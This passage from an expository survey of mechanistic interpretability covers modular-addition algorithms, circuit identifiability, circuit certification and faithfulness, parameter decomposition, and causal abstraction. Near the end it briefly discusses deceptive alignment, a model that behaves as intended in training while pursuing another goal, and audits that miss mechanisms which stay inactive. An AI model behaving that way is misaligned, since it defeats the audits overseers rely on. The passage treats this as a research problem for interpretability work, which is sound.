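The algorithm can also vary. Adding two angles A and B requires multiplication, because cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B. Attention can provide this, since it multiplies the information it reads by a weight that depends on the input. To see what happens without this multiplication, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant.

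The ordinary transformer added angles, a method called the clock. The transformer with constant attention used a method called the pizza, which averages the positions of the two numbers to get their midpoint inside the circle. The table shows the midpoints for three pairs whose answer is 2, with a modulus of 5 and a frequency of 1.

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction doubled |
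|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 72° | 1 | 144° |
| 0 + 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 144° |
| 3 + 4 | 252° | 0.81 | 504°, or 144° |

All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and doubling the direction of any of them gives the position of 2. The network can do this doubling without multiplying its inputs. For a point (x, y) at distance r and direction t from the centre, |x| − |y| is roughly r × cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

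The midpoint's distance from the centre remains as an extra factor in the score:

pizza score(c) = |cos(180° × k × (a − b)/p)| × cos(360° × k × (a + b − c)/p)

This factor makes some sums harder than others. For 0 + 2 in the example, it reduces the correct answer's lead from 0.69 to 0.21. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is directly opposite 7, and 2 is directly opposite 8. The midpoint of each pair is the centre, so one pizza gives the same output for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, although the answers are 8 and 10.

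Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to identify the algorithm. When they restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. This network answered 32.8% of sums correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the clock network answered all of them correctly with three. Knowing which algorithm a network uses therefore helps predict which sums it will get wrong when damaged.

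Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention at many levels between constant and fully learned. The networks mostly used the pizza algorithm when attention was weak and the clock algorithm when it was strong, and wider networks needed stronger attention to form a clock. Some networks may combine the two, using the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. The choice of algorithm depended heavily on the network's design, but Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in initialisation can also affect it, presumably most often in networks near the boundary between the two algorithms.

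Many of their networks seemed to use neither method. Only 34% of one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly passed a test for circular embeddings. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was 6% to 12%. By contrast, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including this one.

Part of the conflict may come from the test. It takes the four directions in which the embeddings vary most and requires nearly all of the variation along each to follow a single frequency. If a network has two circles of equal size, these directions can mix them, so the network may fail the test even though it uses circles. This can't explain the whole conflict, because Zhong and colleagues also found embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, which they left for future study.

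### One strategy behind the variants

McCracken and colleagues argue that the variants are versions of one abstract algorithm. They examined the total input to each neuron before the ReLU, rather than the embeddings. In one-layer networks, a single wave described this input well for the vast majority of neurons, whether the network was a clock, a pizza or a plain layered network without attention. Neurons with different frequencies also looked alike once the numbers were reordered to follow the circle.

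Their account builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose the modulus is 15, and the answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The first remainder narrows the answer to 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, and the second narrows it to 4, 9 or 14. Mathematicians call each of these sets a coset. Only 14 is in both, so it is the answer.

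A prime modulus has no such divisors, but waves can narrow down the answer in a similar way. Take a modulus of 11 and two waves that peak at 0. The wave of frequency 1 is positive for 9, 10, 0, 1 and 2, and the wave of frequency 4 is positive for 5, 8, 0, 3 and 6. Only 0 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets, because their members are close together on the circle for that frequency instead of sharing an exact remainder. In a network, the narrowing is gradual, because each wave raises the scores of some answers more than others.

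They also calculated how many frequencies this strategy needs. Their theorem treats the score as a sum of m equally strong waves with random frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other answer by more than δ × m if:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here n is the modulus. For n = 59, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.3, so four frequencies are enough. A modulus 100 times as large needs only eight. In experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in clocks, pizzas and layered networks.

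This prediction and a test with a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, make the theory more than a description that would fit any successful network. Networks that approximate the Chinese remainder theorem might be expected to favour frequencies that produce exact cosets, and all the architectures did. McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with fitted waves and found that the networks usually remained accurate. In the later layers of transformers, they had to add waves that depend on the sum a + b.

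Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings don't fit the logarithmic pattern. They use every possible frequency, which would be 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer or learned embeddings reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains some of the variation in terms of phase, the position at which a wave peaks. The alignment between a neuron's phases for the two inputs determines the shape of the representation in the middle of the network. The pizza's disc is a flattened view of a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface that records both inputs' angles separately. Despite these differences, the networks' output scores tend to end up with a common geometry.

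Modular addition therefore provides good evidence that networks share a family of algorithms, but weak evidence that they share individual components. Knowing the shared strategy helps a researcher decide what to look for in a new network, but the researcher still has to inspect that network to learn which frequencies it uses and whether it handles opposite numbers poorly.

### Two accounts of permutations

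Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The permutations of five objects form another group, where combining two permutations means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for all groups, in which the network represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so multiplying them adds their angles.

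The account fits some groups better than others. It explained 95% to 99% of the variance in the scores for modular addition, but only 46% to 68% for the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon. In one run on permutations of five objects, it explained 59%. These networks also made almost no errors, so a good part of how they produced their scores remained unexplained.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a rival account in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team studied permutation networks trained under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead of matrix multiplication. For example, the permutations that move object 1 to place 2 form a coset. If one permutation moves object 1 to place 4, and the next moves whatever is in place 4 to place 2, the combined permutation must move object 1 to place 2.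 This reduces the 120 possible answers to 24, and a few more facts of this kind determine the answer.

Two research teams described the same kind of network differently. If the conditions really were the same, the seed is unlikely to explain the disagreement. McCracken and colleagues side with the coset account and conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any mathematical group, but they haven't tested groups between the extremes of modular addition and permutations.

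### Circuits in language models

Researchers rarely know in advance what algorithms a language model might use, so they tend to study narrow behaviours. An early example is the continuation of repeated patterns by attention heads called induction heads. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues discovered in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly early in training, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position*. Because induction heads are defined by their algorithm, heads in different positions of different models can qualify.

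Another well-studied behaviour is indirect object identification. Given the text "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) summarises two comparisons from 2024. Merullo and colleagues found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of all sizes use a consistent circuit that differs from GPT-2's.

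The larger Pythia models needed more components even where the algorithm stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues also followed the models through training, and Biderman and colleagues report that the high-level mechanisms were consistent during training too.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the random seed, because models of different sizes differ in design, and GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data. Biderman and colleagues complain that most circuit analysis covers a single model. Researchers who find a circuit in the small GPT-2 usually don't know whether it would exist in a copy trained from another seed.

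Some evidence suggests that the seed can affect more than which components a network uses. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that, near the point where an ability emerges, training runs fall into clusters that generalise in different ways. Other studies they cite link these clusters to different internal mechanisms. This resembles the boundary between the clock and pizza algorithms, where a small change can switch a network from one to the other.

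Copies of Pythia that differ only in seed, like those McCann compared, allow a more direct test. Researchers can search each copy for the circuit behind one behaviour, but they first need to know how much the search results vary on a single copy.

### Several explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that this variation is a problem in principle. As Sun and Toneva describe the result, one algorithm can fit several circuits, and one circuit can fit several algorithms. A network's explanation is therefore not identifiable: the usual tests don't single out one correct answer. This applies whether researchers propose an algorithm and look for it in the network, or find a circuit and then interpret it.

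A model with redundant parts can easily contain several circuits for the same task. Suppose two attention heads each raise the score of "Mary" by 2, and the rest of the model leaves "John" ahead by 1. Either head is enough to produce "Mary", so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return one head on one run and the other head on the next. If this happened with two copies of a model trained from different seeds, someone might wrongly conclude that the seed had changed the circuit.

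The same circuit can also support two interpretations. Take a network that reports whether exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is on:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y)

h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

answer yes if h₁ − 2h₂ > 0.5

One interpretation is that the network does arithmetic, adding its inputs modulo 2. The first neuron counts the inputs that are on, and the second makes the network subtract 2 if the count reaches 2. The other interpretation is logical. The first neuron is active if at least one input is on, the second is active if both are, and the answer is yes if only the first is active.

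Both interpretations give the right answer for all four inputs. They also pass a common causal test, in which a researcher runs the network on one input but replaces a neuron's activation with its value from another input. For example, setting h₁ to 2 and h₂ to 0 gives an output of 2, which counts as yes. Both interpretations predict this, the arithmetic one because nothing is subtracted from the count and the logical one because only the first neuron is active. The two agree on every other combination too.

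Someone could reply that the logical interpretation is just a less detailed version of the arithmetic one, since it doesn't distinguish a count of 1 from a count of 2. Sun and Toneva argue more generally that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of detail. At one extreme, the interpretation is the whole circuit, and universality is nearly impossible because nothing else can implement it. At the other, it records only inputs and outputs, so every network with the same behaviour implements it and universality is trivial.

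This difficulty differs from the one in the argument from disorder, because a network with several good interpretations can be interpreted, though perhaps in too many ways.

### Variation that comes from the search

The circuit that researchers find also depends on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) points out that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change the circuit unpredictably. It cites Méloux and colleagues, who found that even paraphrasing the prompts changes the circuits markedly. The network's weights stay the same, so the seed cannot explain these differences.

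Their remedy is to repeat the search many times, each time deleting a random part of the examples, and to count how often each component appears. A component is certified as part of the circuit if its share of appearances exceeds a threshold τ. It is certified as outside the circuit if its share of absences does, and otherwise the method makes no decision. If each example has a probability q of being deleted, a certified decision holds for any r changes to the examples, where:

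r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln q, rounded down

With q = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4, so adding, removing or replacing up to four examples would leave every certified decision unchanged, at the confidence level the researchers choose.

In GPT-2, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. Many connections in an ordinary circuit may therefore reflect the choice of examples more than the behaviour under study. A search method with a consistent bias would also return stable results, so certification doesn't prove that the remaining circuit is correct.

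Choosing between circuits is also a problem. Researchers usually score a circuit by its faithfulness, which measures how well it preserves the model's output when they replace the signals from everything outside it. The replacement signals may be taken from another prompt, averaged over many prompts, or set to zero. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and tested which better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts.

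For circuits from four automated search methods, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 13% to 24% of pairs, even with replacements from other prompts. The error rate depended heavily on the choice of replacement. In one task, a model must complete a year with one later than a given year. Among circuits that the researchers made by editing a published circuit for this task, the ranking was wrong in 4.4% of pairs with replacements from other prompts and in 53.4% with zeros.

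Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the replaced signals, which give the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 persistent errors, although the researchers had selected these cases. Their measure of the better circuit also relies on replacements from other prompts, so it reveals the mechanism only indirectly.

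Studies that compare models trained from different seeds therefore need the same kind of baseline as comparisons of sparse autoencoders. Here, that baseline is how much two searches on the same model disagree.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva work around the lack of a unique interpretation by proposing that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two models share an interpretation without first deciding what it is.

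The method first makes variants of each model by changing components outside the circuit for the behaviour, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then measures how well a linear map can convert between a model's activations and those of its own variant, and between the model's activations and those of the other model. The model's own variant should be closer than the other model only about half the time if the two models use the same algorithm, and nearly always if they use different ones.

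Each of n rounds makes one such comparison from each model's side. If s is the number of comparisons in which a model's own variant was at least as close, the score is:

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

With 100 rounds and 104 such comparisons, congruity is 0.96. With 190, it is 0.10.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They devised six ways to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, then built 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Networks with different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43, while sorting and counting networks averaged 0.01. Congruity can therefore detect a shared family of algorithms as well as a shared algorithm.

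On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families of language models, but only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia. This agrees with the earlier circuit studies. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not say why.

The language model result is weaker evidence than the test with known algorithms. GPT-2 and Pythia trained on different data, which could make their activations differ even if they solved the task the same way. The method also relies on an already identified circuit to determine which components it can safely change. If the search returned the wrong circuit, the variants might not share the model's interpretation.

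Copies of one model trained from different seeds would avoid the first problem, because they share a design and training data. If the copies had high congruity but their circuits used different heads, that would suggest that the seed had changed the components but not the algorithm. Low congruity would be harder to interpret, but researchers could use it to choose which copies to examine for differences like that between the clock and pizza algorithms.

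## Reading weights, activations or function

Someone who wants to understand a trained network can read its weights, record its activations or test only its function. A small change to network A, the two-neuron example from earlier, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose someone adds a third neuron:

y = 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 5·ReLU(x − 1000)

If every test input is between −10 and 10, the outputs are the same as before. The new neuron's activation is always zero, so recording activations reveals nothing unusual either. But the weights show that the slope increases by 5 at x = 1000.

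The individual weights are still arbitrary, since rescaling could turn the last term into 0.5·ReLU(10x − 10,000) without changing the switching point (10,000/10 = 1000) or the added slope (10 × 0.5 = 5). Someone who reads weights therefore has to look for combinations like these. They are easy to find here because the neuron's input is x itself. In a deep network, a neuron's inputs are the activations of earlier layers, so the value of x at which it switches depends on all of those layers.

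| | Weights | Activations | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher reads | The fixed numbers that define the computation | The internal numbers on chosen inputs | The outputs on chosen inputs |
| Arbitrary differences that drop out | None, until the researcher corrects for symmetries | Some, such as rotations, after alignment | All internal differences |
| What the researcher can miss | What the numbers mean | Mechanisms that are inactive on those inputs, and whether the network uses what is there | Behaviour on other inputs, and how the network produces its answers |
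| How to check a claim | Remove or edit part of the weights and predict the result | Change an activation and predict the result | Try new inputs |

### Splitting the weights into pieces

The most developed way of reading weights is parameter decomposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a version that writes a network's whole list of weights as a sum of simpler lists. Ideally, each simpler list is one mechanism, and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. The method assumes that mechanisms combine by addition, which was roughly true in the paper's small networks. Whether it is true in larger ones remains open.

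That version was expensive, because each list was as long as the network's full list of weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead split each weight matrix W into much smaller pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece has a read direction v and a write direction u. It multiplies u by the input's component along v and adds the result to the output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. Rotating the activations also doesn't change what the pieces do, because their read directions rotate too.

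The matrix does not determine the pieces by itself. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has at least two simple splits:

| | Read directions | Write directions |
|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
| Split 2 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5) |

Both splits add up to the same matrix. If the layer only receives multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), split 1 needs one piece per input and split 2 needs both. If it only receives multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. The method looks for splits that need few pieces per input, so its result depends on the data as well as the weights.

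Training the pieces involves four steps:

1. For each input, a small extra network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece.
2. The program draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each piece and multiplies the piece by m = g + (1 − g)·r.
3. It runs the network with these altered pieces and penalises any change in the output.
4. It also penalises high importances, so that as few pieces as possible count as important.

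A separate penalty makes the pieces add up to the original weights. When g is 1, m is also 1 and the piece stays intact. When g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1, so the output has to stay the same whether the piece is present, absent or partly present.

The random numbers differ between pieces so that the method can detect pieces whose effects cancel out. Suppose one piece raises an output by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all supposedly unimportant pieces at once could miss them both. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so the method has to treat both as important.

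The 2025 experiments covered only toy models with known mechanisms. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Besides drawing r at random, they used an optimiser to search for the values of r that damage the output most. They also added a penalty on pieces that are important for many inputs, because one piece could otherwise combine two unrelated mechanisms.

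### What the pieces of a language model do

Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. Only about 10,000 pieces were in use after training, and on average 205 of them were important at each position in a text.

The number of pieces in use seems to depend more on the model than on the researchers' settings. When they made between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. In the transcoders they used for comparison, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, the number of entries in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

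Many pieces also had recognisable roles. The researchers tested this by asking a language model to pick out the one text in a group on which a given piece was not important. The model did about as well as it did with ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

The pieces can reveal computations spread over several components. One attention head in the model's second layer directs most of its attention to the previous token, so a researcher who studied heads separately might attribute this behaviour to that head alone. But the decomposition found a pair of pieces that produce it across several heads. Removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had little effect.

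Removing pieces can also test an explanation of a particular prediction. Given the text "< u , v", the model assigned a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Removing one piece lowered this to 0.158, removing another instead lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. These two pieces are only part of the explanation. One search found a set of 14 that could make the prediction by itself, but the set failed when an optimiser partly restored the pieces outside it.

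A stronger test is whether editing a piece has a predictable effect. The researchers chose a piece that is important at the start of text emoticons, such as after the colon in ":)", and changed its write direction to favour the letter "o", which makes the surprised face ":o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers chose this task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons, so the result may not be typical.

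The decomposition is far from a complete account of the model. Running the model with only the important pieces raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training compute. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million entries gave a figure of 10%, so this result is not unusually bad, although such different models are hard to compare.

A more serious problem is that supposedly unimportant pieces can matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues let an optimiser alter only those pieces, then measured the KL divergence between the altered model and the original, which is zero when their predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, by which point the altered model's predictions had little to do with the original's. They argue that requiring complete resistance to such an optimiser would be too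 strict, because it can add up tiny interference effects that never combine in practice. They don't know how much resistance is enough.

The results also vary between seeds, as they do for SAEs. The researchers repeated the decomposition on the same model with a different seed and looked for the closest match to each piece:

| What they compared | Average cosine of closest matches | Same measure before training |
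|---|---|---|
| Write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Transcoders trained in the usual way, one layer at a time, reached 0.81. Reading weights instead of activations therefore does not avoid unstable dictionaries. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct one. Since they kept the model fixed, the experiment can't show whether models trained from different seeds consist of the same pieces.

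### Weights in context

A weight may do different jobs on different inputs, which is one reason to doubt that weights can be interpreted on their own. On this view, the natural unit is a weight together with a group of inputs on which it does one job. Parameter decomposition is partly consistent with this, since the importance of each piece of the decomposition depends on the input. It is hard to group inputs without imposing human categories, such as French texts or algebra problems.

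One possible approach is to compare how a small change to each weight θᵢ would affect the outputs on two inputs:

similarity(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ)

In the original network A, the similarity between x = 2 and x = 5 is 100. Between x = 2 and x = −2 it is 0, because no weight affects both outputs. The measure therefore separates the network's two jobs correctly, but it still depends partly on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight changes the 100 to 62.5 without changing the function.

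Parameter decomposition also loses some of its advantage over activations because it relies on inputs. The weights determine how the network responds even to inputs that nobody has tried, but a method that uses data to sort the weights may not reveal those responses. In the opening example, the third neuron does not affect the output for any input between −10 and 10. Training a decomposition on those inputs would give no evidence that the neuron is important, and a researcher who then studied only the pieces marked as important would overlook it.

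### Sparse weights and shared subspaces

Researchers can train a network to have weights that are easier to read, instead of untangling those of an ordinary network. Weight-sparse training, for example, forces most of the weights to be exactly zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists it among methods that make a model interpretable by design.

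Suppose each layer has 1,000 neurons. In an ordinary network, a neuron can take input from all 1,000 neurons in the previous layer, so there are a billion paths back from it through three layers. If 99% of the weights are zero, each neuron takes input from about ten others, and there are about a thousand paths. Zeros also make the coordinates less arbitrary, because a rotation would mix the neurons and fill in most of the zeros, making the network less sparse. The order of the neurons would still be arbitrary.

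The main drawback is that the explanation applies to the sparse network, and an ordinary network trained on the same task might use a different method, just as the clock and pizza networks used different methods for modular addition. Researchers would have to show that the sparse and ordinary networks work alike, or use the sparse network itself and accept any loss of performance.

Different networks' weights might also share structure as a group, even if no individual weights match. For example, the weights of many models might lie close to a single small subspace. If the models were fine-tuned from the same starting weights, a shared subspace could simply reflect their common origin. If they were trained from different seeds, researchers would first have to align the coordinates, as Guth and colleagues did when they compared the weight covariances of small image classifiers.

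A shared subspace would be useful for compressing models or choosing where to start training, but it would explain little about what each model does. For example, the weights of all functions y = ax + b lie in the same two-dimensional subspace, but the functions can have any slope and intercept.

### Activations and what the network uses

Activations are easier to interpret than weights because a researcher can see which texts or images produce them. As the earlier comparisons showed, two networks' activations can also match up to a rotation when their weights look unrelated. But a researcher may be able to read a property from the activations that the network doesn't use to produce its answer.

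Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for French text, the second is 1 for questions, and the next layer computes:

y = 2h₁ + 0·h₂

A researcher could identify questions perfectly from h₂, although the output doesn't depend on it. For a French question, the activations (h₁, h₂) are (1, 1) and the output is 2. If the researcher intervenes and sets h₂ to 0, the output stays at 2, but setting h₁ to 0 lowers the output to 0.

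Finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it, so Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should keep the two steps separate. They cite work from 2021 which found that models encode linguistic properties even when their training task doesn't require them.

An intervention that changes the output still doesn't show what a component does. In the example, setting h₁ to 0 lowers the output to 0, which would happen whether h₁ contributes in proportion to its size or works like a switch that adds 2 whenever it is above zero. Setting h₁ to 0.5 distinguishes the two, because the output would be 1 if the contribution is proportional and 2 if h₁ works like a switch. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the supposed operation in advance and predicting which quantities should change and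 which should not.

Other parts of a network may also compensate for the change. When researchers remove an attention head, later components can partly make up for it, by amounts that vary with the input. Hu and colleagues compare this to experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the birds' singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their singing. The immediate effect came from disturbing other circuits, so it didn't reliably show what the region itself did.

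Testing parts both separately and together can show how they depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a region in both halves of the mouse brain that mice use to plan movements. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both, activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. The two sides were therefore partly redundant and each could restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have shown.

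The intervention can also distort the result, as in the faithfulness tests described earlier. Geng and colleagues found the same problem in partly artificial models whose mechanisms they knew in advance. They compared one known circuit with edited versions of it. The worse circuit got the better score in 71.7% of pairs when they replaced signals with zeros, but in only 1.1% when they replaced them with signals from other prompts.

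Bushnaq and colleagues found a related weakness in transcoders that replace all of a model's feedforward layers. They trained some transcoders on the model's original activations and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders, then tested each kind under both conditions. The table shows how much the replacements raised the model's loss, which rose least when transcoders were tested under the same condition they were trained in.

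| Replacement | Tested as in training | Tested under the other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 | about 1.6 to 2.2 |

The important pieces of the weights raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition. Transcoders could do better in the setting they were trained for, but partly because they learned to compensate for each other's errors. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that they compute what the original layers compute.

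Parts of a network can also read the same activations in different ways. In the space for French and questions, one neuron might read the French property, another the question property, and a third the number of properties present. An SAE can reconstruct the activations with one entry for each property. Adding a third entry whose value is always the total would make the reconstruction too large. The dictionary therefore can't include all three quantities at full strength, although the network uses them all. The weights show the three read directions separately, as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

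### Function and its blind spots

Testing only the function avoids these difficulties. Internal disorder has no effect on the comparison, and researchers can compare networks of any design. But they can only test a sample of inputs. Suppose two networks disagree on one input in a million. The probability that N random tests all miss the difference is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^N

This is about 90% for 100,000 tests and 37% for a million. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the inputs that matter. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as intended during training while pursuing a different goal. More tests of the same kind might not expose such a model.

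Knowing what function a network computes also doesn't show which algorithm it uses. To claim that a network follows a particular algorithm, a researcher has to connect the algorithm's steps to something inside the network. In causal abstraction, a formal method for doing this, the researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations, then checks that changing the variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

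For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first calculates S = a + b and then y = S + c. Here are three networks that all give the right answer by adding up their hidden activations:

| Network | Hidden activations |
|---|---|
| P | a + b, c |
| Q | a, b + c |
| R | a, b, c |

The test uses two inputs, say (1, 2, 3) and (4, 0, 5). The researcher runs the algorithm on the first input but gives S the value it would have on the second, which is 4 + 0 = 4. The algorithm then returns 4 + 3 = 7. A network that follows the algorithm should also return 7 after the corresponding change to its activations.

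In network P, replacing the first activation with 4 gives 4 + 3 = 7, which matches the algorithm's prediction. In network Q, replacing the first activation gives 9, replacing the second gives 6, and replacing both gives 9. None of these is 7, so no neuron in Q corresponds to S, even though Q computes the same function as P. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its predictions are right for every pair of inputs and every variable.

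A weakness of the test is that network R can pass it for an algorithm R doesn't use. R adds all three numbers in one step, so it never calculates a + b separately. But a researcher could describe its activations with the coordinates a + b, b and c. Setting the first coordinate to 4 while keeping b = 2 and c = 3 changes the activations from (1, 2, 3) to (2, 2, 3), and the output is 7, as it would be if R had added a and b first. With other coordinates, R would also pass the test for an algorithm that adds b and c first, or a and c.

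Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence when the researcher has more freedom to choose coordinates. If any nonlinear translation between activations and variables were allowed, the translation could perform most of the algorithm's computation. Permitting only simple translations reduces this risk, but the test could then miss a variable that the network uses in a more complicated form. Even when the coordinates are fixed to individual neurons, two different algorithms can both pass, as in the earlier network that outputs whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

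Causal abstraction also has the same practical limits as other interventions. Nobody can test every pair of inputs to a language model, and the swapped activations may form combinations that never occur in ordinary use. Passing the test is good evidence against algorithms that predict different results, but it doesn't prove that the network follows the proposed algorithm.

### Which target suits which purpose

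For an audit of a single model, it doesn't matter whether another seed would have led to different internals. The greatest danger is a mechanism that stays inactive during the audit. Of the three targets, only the weights contain evidence of it, but the decomposition described above has only been scaled to a model with 67 million weights and may not reveal such a mechanism. Auditors of much larger models therefore have to rely mainly on tests of function and activations. They can use interventions to check particular suspicions, but they can't rule out a hidden mechanism because their tests found none.

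To apply a finding to another model, researchers need a description that still holds when the seed changes, and a list of weights or neurons rarely does. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the level of description as a hypothesis and revisiting it after checking what stays the same across models. Researchers could save the test for a feature instead of its coordinates. For the French feature, they would save the labelled texts, the intervention and its predicted effect, then use these to find the corresponding direction in the new model. If the search failed, they would still have learned that the finding was specific to the old model or that they had described it at the wrong level.

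Explaining learning in general requires more than describing finished networks. Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should ask why a model developed a behaviour, by studying how training produced it. They propose three increasingly demanding signs of progress: predicting a model's properties before training ends, correcting training when it goes wrong, and designing training to produce chosen properties. Researchers can already predict the final loss fairly well from a model's size and compute. They are less able to predict particular behaviours, though they can predict what a model will memorise more accurately from partly trained versions of it than from smaller, fully trained models.

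Predicting a property would not be enough to explain it. Biderman and colleagues point out that someone could make the prediction by fitting a curve to past training runs, without knowing the cause. Reading the weights during training might help find the cause. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing each update to a model as a change to its interpretable pieces, which could show what the model learns at each step, but they have not yet tried this.

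Whether differences between seeds are noise also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over seeds treats anything specific to one seed as needing no explanation. Their example is tracing a behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. One method estimates what would happen if developers shuffled the data and trained again, while another examines only the run that took place. The answers can differ because examples seen late in training have more influence, and shuffling changes which examples come late. Researchers developing a general theory of learning need the average over possible runs, but an engineer investigating why a deployed model misbehaves needs the answer for the run that produced it.
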